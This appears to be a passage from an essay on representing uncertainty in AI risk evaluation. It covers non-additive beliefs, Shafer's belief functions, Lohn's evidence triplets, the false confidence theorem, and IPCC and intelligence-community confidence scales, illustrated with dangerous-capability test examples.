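In the neo-additive model, adding one more outcome is enough to separate confidence from optimism. Chateauneuf and colleagues prove that if at least three mutually exclusive claims have beliefs strictly between 0 and 1, only one combination of π, δ and α fits the capacity. Suppose the evaluator in the third row splits failure into progress past halfway, with a probability of 0.3, and early failure, with a probability of 0.4. Her beliefs are 0.38 in a takeover, 0.38 in progress past halfway, and 0.56 in either. The first two sum to 0.76, and the excess over 0.56 is δα, which is therefore 0.20. Her non-additivity for a takeover is 0, so δ is twice 0.20, or 0.40, and α is 0.5. Subtracting 0.20 from her belief in a takeover and dividing by 0.6 recovers her probability of 0.3.

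The calculation works only if her beliefs have this exact form. Even then, a positive δ does not always mean that she has doubts about the evidence. Chateauneuf and colleagues cite experiments in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones even in lotteries with known odds. A neo-additive capacity fitted to such choices would have a positive δ even though the people knew the odds.

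Wakker, in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, deals with this by splitting the weights that guide a person's choices into a part that reflects her attitude to known risks and a part that depends on belief. Suppose the evaluator values a bet on the model's success as much as a lottery ticket with a known 25 per cent chance of the same prize. If she tends to undervalue gambles, she undervalues both, so that tendency does not affect the 25 per cent. The figure can still reflect a dislike of unknown probabilities, which Wakker also finds in the belief part.

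Paolo Ghirardato and Massimo Marinacci defined aversion to ambiguity (unknown probabilities) by comparing people. One person is more averse than another if she chooses a sure payment over a bet whenever the other does, provided that both value the payments alike. A person is averse to ambiguity if she is more averse than someone who maximises expected utility. A person who uses Choquet integrals meets this definition exactly when her capacity has a non-empty core. Schmeidler had instead identified aversion with convexity. His definition excludes the attacker example, even though the lower probabilities in that example express only caution. Epstein (1999) also gave examples against Schmeidler's definition.

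Ghirardato and Marinacci's benchmark counts every departure from expected utility as a response to ambiguity, including a distortion of known odds, which is the weakness Wakker tried to remedy. Epstein's alternative compares people with anyone whose choices rest on probabilities, whether or not that person maximises expected utility, but the analyst has to specify beforehand which events are unambiguous. Grant and Quiggin avoid subjective probabilities. They define what makes one act more uncertain than another, then compare how strongly people avoid the more uncertain one. All these definitions can rank two evaluators by caution, but none measures how much evidence either has.

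Ghirardato, Marinacci and Fabio Maccheroni later tried to separate the ambiguity a person perceives from her attitude towards it. They keep only the preferences between two bets that stay the same when she mixes both with any third bet, because hedging cannot reverse these. They use these preferences to determine a set of probability functions, which represents the ambiguity, and attribute the rest of her behaviour to her attitude. If she uses a Choquet integral and there are finitely many outcomes, the set contains the weights she would use for each possible ranking of the outcomes, along with all averages of them.

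The separation is incomplete for neo-additive capacities. With the three test outcomes and a δ of 0.4, an evaluator with no optimism has a set in which the probability of a takeover runs from 0.18 to 0.58. If α is 0.5, it runs only from 0.18 to 0.38. Her confidence in π is the same in both cases, but the change in attitude halves the apparent ambiguity. Chateauneuf and colleagues instead assign her the range from 0.18 to 0.58 in both cases and use α to determine where her belief falls within it. The two methods therefore give different amounts of ambiguity for the same choices, and the choices alone cannot show which method is right.

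Izhakian (2012) separates the degree of ambiguity from a person's attitude to it from the start. His model has one level of uncertainty about outcomes and another about their probabilities. He measures both the degree and the attitude at the second level, and together they produce non-additive beliefs. The degree of ambiguity therefore has its own definition, but the analyst must first specify how uncertain the probabilities are. An evaluator can get this from the record of successes and failures if the test is repeatable, but for the attack on the hospital she would again depend on her list of contingencies.

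## Belief functions: evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Schmeidler and his successors inferred non-additive beliefs from people's choices, so a cautious person could look like a poorly informed one. The statistician Glenn Shafer instead built such beliefs directly from evidence. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976), he proposed that a person should divide her belief among the possibilities only as finely as her evidence allows and leave the rest uncommitted.

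In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that he took the mathematics of belief functions from Arthur Dempster, who had used it in the 1960s to calculate upper and lower probabilities in statistics. Shafer found the rules of probability convincing for frequencies and objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief" and applied them to evidence of any kind, including testimony.

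### Mass, Belief and Plausibility

A belief function starts from a mass function *m*, which spreads a total of 1 over sets of possibilities and gives nothing to the empty set. Denœux, in *Theory of belief functions*, reads the mass on a set as the probability of knowing only that the truth lies somewhere in that set. Mass on the set of all possibilities is then the probability of knowing nothing. For any claim *A*:

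Bel(*A*) = the sum of *m*(*B*) over every set *B* that lies wholly inside *A*

Pl(*A*) = the sum of *m*(*B*) over every set *B* that overlaps *A*

Belief is the positive support for a claim. Plausibility is one minus the support for the claim's negation, so Pl(*A*) = 1 − Bel(not-*A*). If all the mass is assigned to single possibilities, belief and plausibility are equal and the belief function is an ordinary probability function.

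Suppose the evaluator has only a damaged log of the test with three possible outcomes (full takeover, progress past halfway, early failure). She gives a probability of 0.1 that the log proves a takeover, 0.6 that it proves only that the model got past halfway, and 0.3 that it proves nothing.

| Claim | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | 0.1 | 1 |
| Past halfway, no takeover | 0 | 0.9 |
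| Early failure | 0 | 0.3 |
| Past halfway, with or without takeover | 0.7 | 1 |

With a single probability function, she would have to divide the 0.6 between a takeover and a failure after halfway, although the log contains no evidence for any particular split.

### Lohn's triplets

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the theory to AI risk. Lohn asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die of which she has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The next roll has a 1/6 chance of landing on the star she has seen, a 2/6 chance of landing on a blank she has seen, and a 3/6 chance of landing on a side she has not seen. Her Belief in a star is therefore 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6. If she assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, her probability of a star is 1/3.

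Lohn writes the assessment of a claim such as "AI will cause a catastrophe" as a triplet [C, N, I]. C is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6].

An expert who says only "20 per cent" could mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], with some reason to expect a catastrophe and none to rule it out, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], with no ignorance. Lohn therefore proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. An analyst who thinks an expert is only 30 per cent reliable can also apply what Shafer calls discounting, which means multiplying C and N by 0.3 and moving the remainder to ignorance. This turns [0.2, 0.8, 0] into [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

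### Combining two experts

As Seidenfeld, in *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions*, notes, Shafer's theory differs from Bayesian inference in its rule for combining evidence as well as in its non-additive beliefs. Dempster's rule takes two independent bodies of evidence and proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply each mass in the first by each mass in the second.
2. Give each product to the possibilities that the two sets have in common.
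3. Add up the products for which the sets have nothing in common. This total is the conflict, *K*.
4. Discard the conflict and divide every other total by 1 − *K*.

Lohn's two invented experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The products that support a catastrophe are 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 and 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17, which add up to a combined Belief of 0.32. The remaining 0.68 is ignorance, and there is no conflict.

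Shafer had a simpler way to reach this number. When evidence supports one claim to degree *s* and leaves the rest uncommitted, he defines its "weight of evidence" as

w = −ln(1 − *s*)

The first expert's evidence has a weight of 0.163 and the second's has a weight of 0.223. Combining them multiplies the uncommitted parts, 0.85 and 0.8, which is the same as adding the weights. The total weight is 0.386, so the combined degree of support is 1 − e^(−0.386) = 0.32. Bishop George Hooper used the same rule for agreeing witnesses in the seventeenth century.

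Shafer's weight counts only the support for one side, so evidence against a catastrophe gets its own weight, whereas Keynes gave a claim and its negation the same weight. Shafer's weight also has a unit and a rule of addition, which Keynes did not think weight had in general, but the rule applies only to independent evidence. Ten independent experts with 15 per cent support each would produce a Belief of 0.80. An analyst who wrongly treated ten readers of the same article as independent would reach the same figure from one article.

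The results change when the experts have no ignorance and their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The product for agreement is 0.03 on a catastrophe and 0.68 on no catastrophe. The conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule divides both products by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The computer scientist Ronald Yager proposed moving the conflict to ignorance instead.

| The experts' triplets | Conflict | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
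|---|---|---|---|
| [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 0 | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0] | 0.29 | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] | 0.026 | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

The last row shows the second pair of experts after the analyst judges each 30 per cent reliable and discounts their evidence accordingly. This raises the combined Belief in a catastrophe under Dempster's rule from 0.042 to 0.078, because discounting removes most of their evidence against it.

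Dempster's rule combines experts' estimates of 15 and 20 per cent into 4.2 per cent, which is lower than either estimate. Lohn's explanation is that each expert independently supplies strong evidence against a catastrophe. That holds if both started from even odds. Suppose instead that both started at 1 per cent, and separate discoveries moved one to 15 per cent and the other to 20. Each discovery is then strong evidence *for* a catastrophe, and by Bayes's theorem someone who knew both should estimate the probability at about 81 per cent. Anyone applying Dempster's rule to experts' probabilities needs to know the experts' starting probabilities, which the triplets do not record.

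The choice between the two rules also determines whether new evidence can add to ignorance. In a courtroom example that Lohn adapts from Shafer, Mrs Peacock is 80 per cent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, which leaves ignorance of 0.2. Miss Scarlett is 75 per cent reliable and accuses Professor Plum. There is only one killer, so the witnesses cannot both be right, and the conflict between them is 0.6 (0.8 × 0.75). Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, and ignorance falls to 0.125. Yager's rule gives 0.2 and 0.15, and ignorance rises to 0.65. Dempster's rule fits better with Keynes's view that relevant evidence always adds weight, while Yager's fits Weatherson's example of a poker player who becomes less sure what to think after learning more.

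A practical drawback of Yager's rule is that the result depends on the order of combination. If a third expert with [0.1, 0.9, 0] joins the two in the middle row, the final ignorance is 0.095 if she is added last, but 0.125 if she and the second expert are combined first. An analyst can avoid this by multiplying all three triplets before moving any conflict to ignorance, which gives an ignorance of 0.385.

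### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dropping ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

This gives 1/3 for the die. It also shows how much a single probability can leave out. An expert who puts the probability of human extinction at 0.25 might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], because 0.001/0.004 is also 0.25.

The second reading is hard to accept because someone with almost no evidence either way would report a fairly confident 0.25 from the ratio between two tiny numbers. If she split her ignorance equally between the two outcomes, her probability would be 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499. Lohn remarks in a footnote that, for a Bayesian, ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. The footnote does not support the formula, because combining this triplet with a 50–50 prior by Dempster's rule also gives 0.499.

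The formula gives worse results in other cases. The expert with [0.15, 0, 0.85] has a little evidence for a catastrophe and none against, yet the formula gives a probability of 1. For total ignorance it gives 0/0. Discounting never changes the answer, so an expert the analyst considers 0.1 per cent reliable contributes the same probability as one the analyst trusts completely.

A defender could say that this last feature is the purpose of the formula, since C/(C + N) measures the balance of the evidence and I indicates how little evidence there is. That works for the die if the three visible sides are a fair sample of all six. But dropping ignorance means assuming that the evidence so far is a fair sample of the evidence still to come, which is seldom true for an unprecedented catastrophe.

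One of Lohn's main points, that a sceptical group and a worried group could have the same Belief in a catastrophe, still holds after the correction, but his numbers do not. He gives the sceptical group, whose probability is 0.001, the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], and the worried group, whose probability is 0.25, the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. If each group splits its ignorance equally, these triplets give probabilities of 0.25 and 0.50, which differ by a factor of 2 instead of 250. The original probabilities would require something like [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499]. The two Beliefs can still be equal, but only if the sceptics claim almost no ignorance.

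### Experts who have read the same evidence

Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume independent evidence. For experts who disagree about the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's masses to a power, here one half, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to one. The discounted triplets in the table combine to [0.052, 0.248, 0.7]. Ignorance stays at 0.7, as it should, because nobody has added any evidence.

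Lohn prefers this method to averaging because it has a property called external Bayesianity, which he says means that the order of combining experts does not matter. In the literature on pooling, including Christian Genest's work with colleagues in the 1980s, a method is instead called externally Bayesian if a group that receives new shared evidence gets the same result whether it updates each member's estimate before pooling or updates the pooled estimate afterwards.

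Suppose two experts assign a claim probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, then both learn something nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Logarithmic pooling gives 0.75 whether they pool or update first. Averaging gives 0.79 if they pool first and 0.70 if they update first, so averaging is not externally Bayesian.

Lohn's own test does not distinguish averaging from logarithmic pooling. He compares two ways of combining three experts' estimates. The first pools A with B and then adds C. The second pools A with C and B with C, then pools the two results. If A, B and C give estimates of 10, 50 and 90 per cent and each step uses equal weights, averaging gives 60 per cent both ways and logarithmic pooling gives 63 per cent both ways. But pooling A with C first and then adding B gives 50 per cent under either method. Order therefore matters for both methods, unless the analyst adjusts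 the weights so that each expert counts equally in the end.

### When worse data make a risk look smaller

The triplets help people describe their ignorance, but a defender of single probabilities could describe it with a second-order distribution instead. Satellite tracking provides a more direct argument for non-additive belief. Operators must decide whether two satellites are close enough to colliding to justify a manoeuvre. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) examines a puzzle that engineers call probability dilution, in which poorer tracking data, beyond a certain point, lower the computed probability of a collision.

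Let *R* be the combined radius of the two satellites and *S* the standard deviation of the error in their relative position, the same in each direction. Suppose the best estimate is that they will miss by 5*R*. If *S* equals *R*, the computed probability of a collision is about 0.001 per cent. It rises to 1.5 per cent when *S* is 3.5*R*, which makes sense because the estimate could be wrong by enough for the satellites to collide. But when *S* is 20*R*, it falls to 0.12 per cent, because the probability is spread over such a wide area that little of it lies in the small region where the satellites would collide.

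Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability cannot exceed

1 − e^(−*R*²/2*S*²)

With an error of ten times the combined radius, this maximum is 0.5 per cent, so the operator will be at least 99.5 per cent confident of safety before looking at any measurements. Errors larger than this are normal. A low alarm threshold helps less as the error grows. A NASA team treated a computed probability above 0.044 per cent as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that, for satellites on course for a head-on collision, this threshold triggers the alarm 91 per cent of the time when *S* is 10*R*, 65 per cent of the time when it is 20*R*, and never when it exceeds about 34*R*.

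They trace the problem to additivity, because any belief that an operator with poor data withholds from "collision" goes to "no collision". That would be right if the satellites moved randomly, since random movement could push two satellites off a collision course, but noise in the measurements doesn't change the satellites' paths.

The false confidence theorem generalises the point. It applies to any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density over an unknown quantity. For any level of belief and any frequency below 100 per cent, whatever the true value of the quantity, there is a false claim to which the method will give at least that much belief at least that often. One such claim is that the quantity lies outside a tiny interval around its true value. Because the density is bounded, a small enough interval nearly always gets very little probability, so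 the false claim gets nearly all of it. More data do not remove the problem, since one can always choose a smaller interval.

A dangerous-capability test can have the same defect. Suppose an evaluator counts a model as dangerous if its true success rate on a network exceeds 0.9, and she starts with a uniform prior over that rate. If she can run only three attempts and all three succeed, her credence that the model is dangerous will be 0.34. With so few attempts, she will end at least 65 per cent confident that the model is not dangerous, whatever the results. Ten successes in ten attempts would bring her credence in danger to 0.69.

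Balch and colleagues propose a condition, from the statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu, that rules this out. The probability of giving a false claim a Belief of 1 − α or more must be at most α. For example, if a claim is false, the method can give it a Belief of 0.95 or more at most 5 per cent of the time. A method that meets this condition for every claim must be non-additive, but not every non-additive method meets it, because a belief function can differ only trivially from a probability function.

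Ordinary confidence intervals satisfy the condition if the user gives Belief 0.95 to the 95 per cent interval and to any claim that contains it, and Belief 0 to everything else. After three successes in three attempts, a one-sided interval for the success rate runs from 0.37 to 1, so the evaluator has Belief 0 that the rate exceeds 0.9 and Belief 0 that it does not. She would need 29 successes in a row before her Belief that the model is dangerous reached 0.95. For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a confidence region around each predicted position and manoeuvring whenever the two regions overlap. With 99.9 per cent regions, collisions occur in at most about 0.2 per cent of encounters, if the errors follow the assumed distribution.

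### Replies to the false confidence theorem

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) agreed about the danger but not about its cause. They use a distribution that looks like a Bayesian one but comes from the behaviour of the measurements. Their confidence in a collision is the probability that satellites exactly *R* apart would have produced a measured distance at least as large as the observed one. When *R* is 2, the measured distance is 5 and the error is 2.5, this confidence is 0.22, while a flat prior gives a collision probability of about 0.05.

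They simulated satellites that would barely collide, with 100,000 sets of measurements at each level of noise. The Bayesian confidence in safety rose as the noise increased. The confidence in safety from their confidence distribution exceeded 0.95 in only 5 per cent of cases, whatever the noise level. A confidence distribution is additive, so the remedy does not require giving up additivity, at least for this claim.

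Martin, Balch and Ferson answered that confidence distributions are also at risk. Lee and Lee (2023) argue in *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* that this answer overlooks the theorem's assumption of a bounded density. The confidence distribution for distance can violate that assumption by putting a lump of confidence on a distance of exactly zero. Lee and Lee also deny that a method must protect against every false claim. People who track satellites don't care about the claim that the distance is anything except 1.37 metres, so a method that controls errors about collisions is good enough for them.

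They also prove a theorem showing a weakness in one common type of belief function that meets Martin and Liu's condition. For any true value, there is some interval around it to which such a function will usually give Belief 0. For example, when the true distance is exactly *R*, Belief in a collision is 0 half the time. This is a serious fault if someone treats low Belief in a collision as a sign of safety, but much less serious if they also read Plausibility, since zero Belief in a collision does not imply any Belief in safety.

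The confidence distribution can give a collision high confidence even when the measurement is almost worthless, which is awkward, though Lee and Lee count it as an advantage. With a combined radius of 2, an error of 100 and a measured distance of 1, it gives a collision a confidence of 1.000, while a flat prior gives 0.000. Nearly all of that confidence is on a distance of exactly zero. Over many very noisy measurements, the average confidence in a collision is about one half, even for satellites that will miss each other. An operator who acted on such figures would catch collisions but also make a great many needless manoeuvres.

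Many Bayesians do not see a paradox. In the comments on an online essay, *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, one critic compares the proof to drawing a very small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anybody would reasonably have been almost certain that the bullet would land outside that circle. Another points out that satellites rarely collide, so someone who knows almost nothing about a particular pair should think a collision unlikely.

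This reply is correct about averages. If the prior matches how often satellites pass at each distance, the computed probabilities will match the frequency of collisions over many encounters. Balch and colleagues instead ask how often the method will miss a collision that is about to happen, and an operator can reasonably care about both questions. But the Bayesian reply needs a prior based on real encounters, and the calculation that Balch and colleagues criticise uses a flat one. Shafer (1982), in *Lindley's Paradox*, had already complained that Bayesian calculations can treat a diffuse prior as strong evidence. The evaluator's uniform prior has this problem, because it makes her 90 per cent confident, before any test, that a model's success rate is below 0.9.

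How much the theorem matters depends on the claim. In *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, Carmichael and Williams (2018) found that the problem is worst when the quantity being estimated is a product or ratio of several unknowns. In one example, the true ratio of two averages is 10. Even with 100 observations of each, the range from 6 to 14 gets a probability of 5 per cent or less in over 80 per cent of data sets. Estimates of harm from AI often multiply several uncertain quantities, such as the rate at which attackers get access to a model and the rate at which their attacks succeed. Analysts should therefore check how their method behaves before trusting a low probability.

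### Zadeh on conflicting evidence

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the way Dempster's rule discards conflict. In his best-known example, one doctor is 99 per cent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. A second doctor is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 per cent. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors allow, so Dempster's rule gives it a Belief of 1, even though both think it very unlikely and 99.99 per cent of the combined mass is in conflict.

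Yager's rule turns that 99.99 per cent into ignorance. In his 1976 book, Shafer instead proposed discounting each source before combining them. If the analyst treats each doctor as 95 per cent reliable, Belief in a tumour drops from 1 to 0.01, and meningitis and concussion get 0.48 each. Even 99.9 per cent reliability brings the tumour down to 0.06. The absurd result therefore requires assuming that neither doctor can be mistaken, and an analyst who made that assumption would have to accept the tumour. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer if the three diagnoses start out equally likely and the doctors' figures are proportional to the likelihoods of their evidence.

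The example is still a warning about how people use the rule. The combined triplet does not show the conflict that the rule removed, so a report should state *K* alongside it. Someone also has to choose the discount, because the experts' triplets do not determine it.

### Pearl on bounds and decisions

In a 1990 paper, Judea Pearl objected that once evidence has been combined, Belief and Plausibility are not always the lowest and highest values that a probability could have. Any belief function on its own does match a credal set with those bounds, but Dempster's rule can produce a Belief that is not the lowest probability consistent with the evidence. Lohn also warns against reading Belief and Plausibility as bounds on a probability.

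A version of the three prisoners puzzle shows how. An evaluator knows that a model can break into exactly one of three networks, A, B or C, and that each is equally likely to be the vulnerable one. A colleague who knows the answer agrees to name a safe network other than A. If B or C is vulnerable, she must name the other. If A is vulnerable, she may name either B or C, and the evaluator has no idea how she would choose.

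Suppose she names B. Dempster's rule eliminates the case where B is vulnerable and leaves A and C with 1/3 each, which become 1/2 each after rescaling. Belief and Plausibility for A are now both 1/2. If *q* is the probability that the colleague would name B when A is vulnerable, Bayes's theorem puts the probability of A at *q*/(1 + *q*), which ranges from 0 to 1/2, so the calculated Belief is the highest of these values rather than the lowest.

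The result would have been the same if she had named C. The evaluator therefore knows beforehand that her Belief in A will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever she hears. If she sets prices by her Beliefs, she will sell a ticket that pays £90 on A for £30 now and buy it back for £45 later, a guaranteed loss of £15. Pearl concluded that beliefs updated in this way cannot be a basis for rational decisions.

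Shafer answers the first part by saying that he meant Belief to describe how far the evidence supports a claim, not to bound an unknown true probability. He wanted to reserve the word "probability" for objective chances. Shafer's *Constructive Probability* presents the theory as a way to split confusing evidence into independent parts, judge each part and combine the judgements. Dempster's rule is appropriate only where the uncertainties are distinct. A defender can add that the colleague's answer depends on which network is vulnerable and on her habits, so a proper analysis would have to represent both.

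In *Two Theories of Probability* (1978), Shafer challenges Bayesians to handle decisions better than belief functions do. He argues that in practice Bayesians seldom start with a complete probability distribution and condition it on what they learn. Instead, they use the rules of probability to organise judgements they make after seeing the evidence. In his view, only success in doing so can justify their method, which puts it on a par with belief functions.

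That parity holds for describing evidence, but it does not remove the £15 loss. Lohn reports that even Pearl granted that belief functions offer "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". An evaluator can safely use the triplets to tell a developer that she has Belief 0.1 in a takeover and Plausibility 1. To set a price or decide on a release, she also needs a rule for turning those two numbers into a choice, and she must check that the rule does not commit her to a guaranteed loss when the next piece of evidence arrives.

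## Fourth view: state a probability and a separate level of confidence

On the fourth view, a person states a probability and separately reports how well supported she thinks it is. A range, a capacity or a belief function instead reflects the amount of evidence in the numbers themselves. After 3 successes in 10 attempts, an evaluator would give the next attempt a one-third probability of success with low confidence, and after 33 in 100 she would give the same probability with higher confidence. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts already report roughly this way, and philosophers have tried to work out what the level of confidence means.

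### Two scales for climate findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors two scales in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The first, likelihood, expresses the probability of an event or outcome in seven standard terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 per cent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent).

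The second scale, confidence, has five levels, from "very low" to "very high". Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence tends to rise with both ratings, but no formula sets the level, so two teams with the same ratings may choose different levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability and ask authors to explain in the text how they reached each rating.

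*Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) quotes a finding from the panel's 2013 report that, in the Northern Hemisphere, 1983 to 2012 was "likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1400 years", with "medium confidence" added in brackets. "Likely" means that the panel gives the claim a probability of at least 66 per cent. This probability can't be a frequency, because the period either was the warmest or it wasn't. "Medium confidence" describes the support for the panel's judgement. It does not lower the 66 per cent or mean that the claim has a middling chance of being true. If new evidence about past temperatures supported the same judgement, the panel could keep "likely" and raise the confidence to "high".

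The phrase "medium confidence" also serves as a warning, because authors may leave out the confidence level when it is high or very high. It is less clear whether these authors should have given a likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues imply in one paragraph that authors can give a likelihood with a lower confidence level if they state that level, but in another they want high or very high confidence before anyone gives the likelihood of an event. They also expected most findings to carry either a confidence level or a likelihood, but not both, so a reader who sees only "medium confidence" gets no probability.

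Confidence in this sense covers agreement as well as Keynes's weight. The panel with 2,000 pages of conflicting test reports has a lot of evidence but little agreement, while an evaluator with ten attempts has little evidence and perhaps nobody who disagrees with it. Both might report medium confidence, but the panel would benefit from resolving the conflict and the evaluator from running more attempts. Readers therefore learn more if they also see the separate ratings for evidence and agreement.

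### Intelligence and risk analysis

Researchers at the US National Intelligence University list the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate was badly wrong. In 2004 Congress required a review of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty and confidence properly, and a 2007 directive required analysts to state their level of confidence and its basis.

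The directive's successor, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has seven bands of probability, each with its own terms. Confidence rests on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence. A hurried reader could take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" as a statement about how unlikely the attack is, so analysts have to write that an attack is unlikely and then, in a new sentence, that they have high confidence in this judgement. IPCC reports routinely put both in one sentence.

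The same word can also mean different things on the two scales. The table gives the narrowest standard term that fits each probability.

| Probability | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | unlikely | unlikely |
| 0.60 | about as likely as not | likely |
| 0.85 | likely | very likely |
| 0.97 | very likely | almost certain |

An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving the probability as a number. Confidence has no equally simple fix, because neither institution defines "high" or "medium" by anything a reader could measure.

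The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven uses "strength of knowledge" to describe how well knowledge supports a probability. Under a scheme he and Roger Flage published in 2009, knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts agree, and the phenomenon is understood well enough to model. Knowledge that badly fails even one of these conditions can be weak. The scheme suits AI tests because, if the claim is about a defended company, a thousand attempts on an undefended network meet the condition about data but not the one about assumptions.

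Kutej and Rass (2026) take a similar position in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, after a search that began with about 370 publications. They define risk in terms of consequences and their likelihoods, and use uncertainty to qualify the confidence in those estimates. They treat ignorance separately, as a situation where nobody can sensibly give even a range. They also found that methods based on ordinary probabilities are still the most common.

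### Ranking probability functions

None of these practices defines what it means to hold a probability with more or less confidence. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who invented Miss Julie and her three tennis matches, proposed a definition in 1982. They start with a credal set and add a measure of how reliable each function in it is, given what the person knows. Miss Julie's probability is 50 per cent for all three matches, but her ranking of the functions differs. For the players she knows thoroughly, only functions that give probabilities close to 0.5 are reliable. For the strangers, she has no reason to rank any function above another. For the professional and the amateur, the reliable functions give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

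Hill keeps the ranking but drops the numerical measure. In his model, a person has a series of credal sets, each inside the next, and each set corresponds to a level of confidence. A judgement is any statement about probabilities, such as "the probability of black is at least 0.4". The person holds a judgement at a given level if it is true of every probability function in that level's set. Higher levels have larger sets, and fewer statements are true of every function in a larger set, so she holds fewer judgements at those levels.

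Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, each black or white, and someone draws twice with replacement, getting black once. Her smallest set of probability functions might contain only those that give black a probability of 0.5. The next might contain every function that gives black a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the largest every function between 0.01 and 0.99. She then holds "0.5" with low confidence and "between 0.25 and 0.75" with high confidence. These judgements are compatible because the first implies the second. If she had drawn a million times and half the draws were black, she could hold "0.5" at every level of confidence.

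With a single credal set, she would have to choose between stating a probability of 0.5 and showing how little evidence she has for it. If the set contained only 0.5, it would not show that she had drawn just two balls. If it ran from 0.25 to 0.75, she would no longer hold that the probability is 0.5, although most people in her position would say so if asked. Hill considers the main fault of a single set to be that it treats her as either holding a judgement or not, although confidence comes in degrees.

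Hill does not prescribe how to build the family. For a count of successes, one could use Walley's committee, whose members start as if they had already seen some attempts. The lowest level contains only the evaluator with the uniform prior, and each higher level adds members whose starting opinions take more evidence to change.

| Level of confidence | Starting opinions admitted | Range after 3 in 10 | Range after 33 in 100 |
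|---|---|---|---|
| Low | uniform prior only | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Medium | worth up to 2 attempts | 0.250 to 0.417 | 0.324 to 0.343 |
| High | worth up to 5 attempts | 0.200 to 0.533 | 0.314 to 0.362 |
| Very high | worth up to 20 attempts | 0.100 to 0.767 | 0.275 to 0.442 |

With the short record, the evaluator has only low confidence that the probability lies between 0.28 and 0.39, but the long record raises her confidence to high. The sceptical colleague, whose starting opinion carries as much weight as ten attempts, joins the committee only at the top confidence level, so even she would accept any judgement held at that level.

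### Making two people's confidence comparable

The cutoffs of 2, 5 and 20 in the table are arbitrary, and another evaluator might reserve "high" for judgements that opinions worth 50 attempts would not change. Hill's model doesn't define "high" either, because it only requires experts to say which of two judgements they are more confident in, not by how much. This makes the model easier to use, but two experts who both report high confidence may mean different things.

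Hill's solution copies a familiar way of comparing credences. Suppose Ann and Bob both consider an event as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 15 blue ones. They can then agree that they both give it a credence of 0.25. This works because of the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which implies that someone who knows only that an event has a chance of 0.25 should give it a credence of 0.25.

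For confidence, Hill uses a different urn:

1. The urn holds 20 balls, each red or blue, and nobody knows how many are red.
2. Someone draws 2*n* balls with replacement, and exactly *n* are red.
3. Ann considers the judgement that the next ball will be red with a probability of at least 0.4.

As *n* grows, the judgement and the proportion of red stay the same, and only the amount of evidence increases. Ann places her confidence in any other judgement on this scale by finding the *n* at which she would be just as confident about the urn. If her confidence in a range for an AI model matches her confidence about the urn after ten draws, five of them red, she reports level 5. If Bob reports level 50 for the same range, they both know he is more confident than she is. The scale assumes that rational people are more confident in a judgement when their only information gives it more weight. Hill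 presents this assumption as a second Principal Principle. He also had an online tool built to collect such reports.

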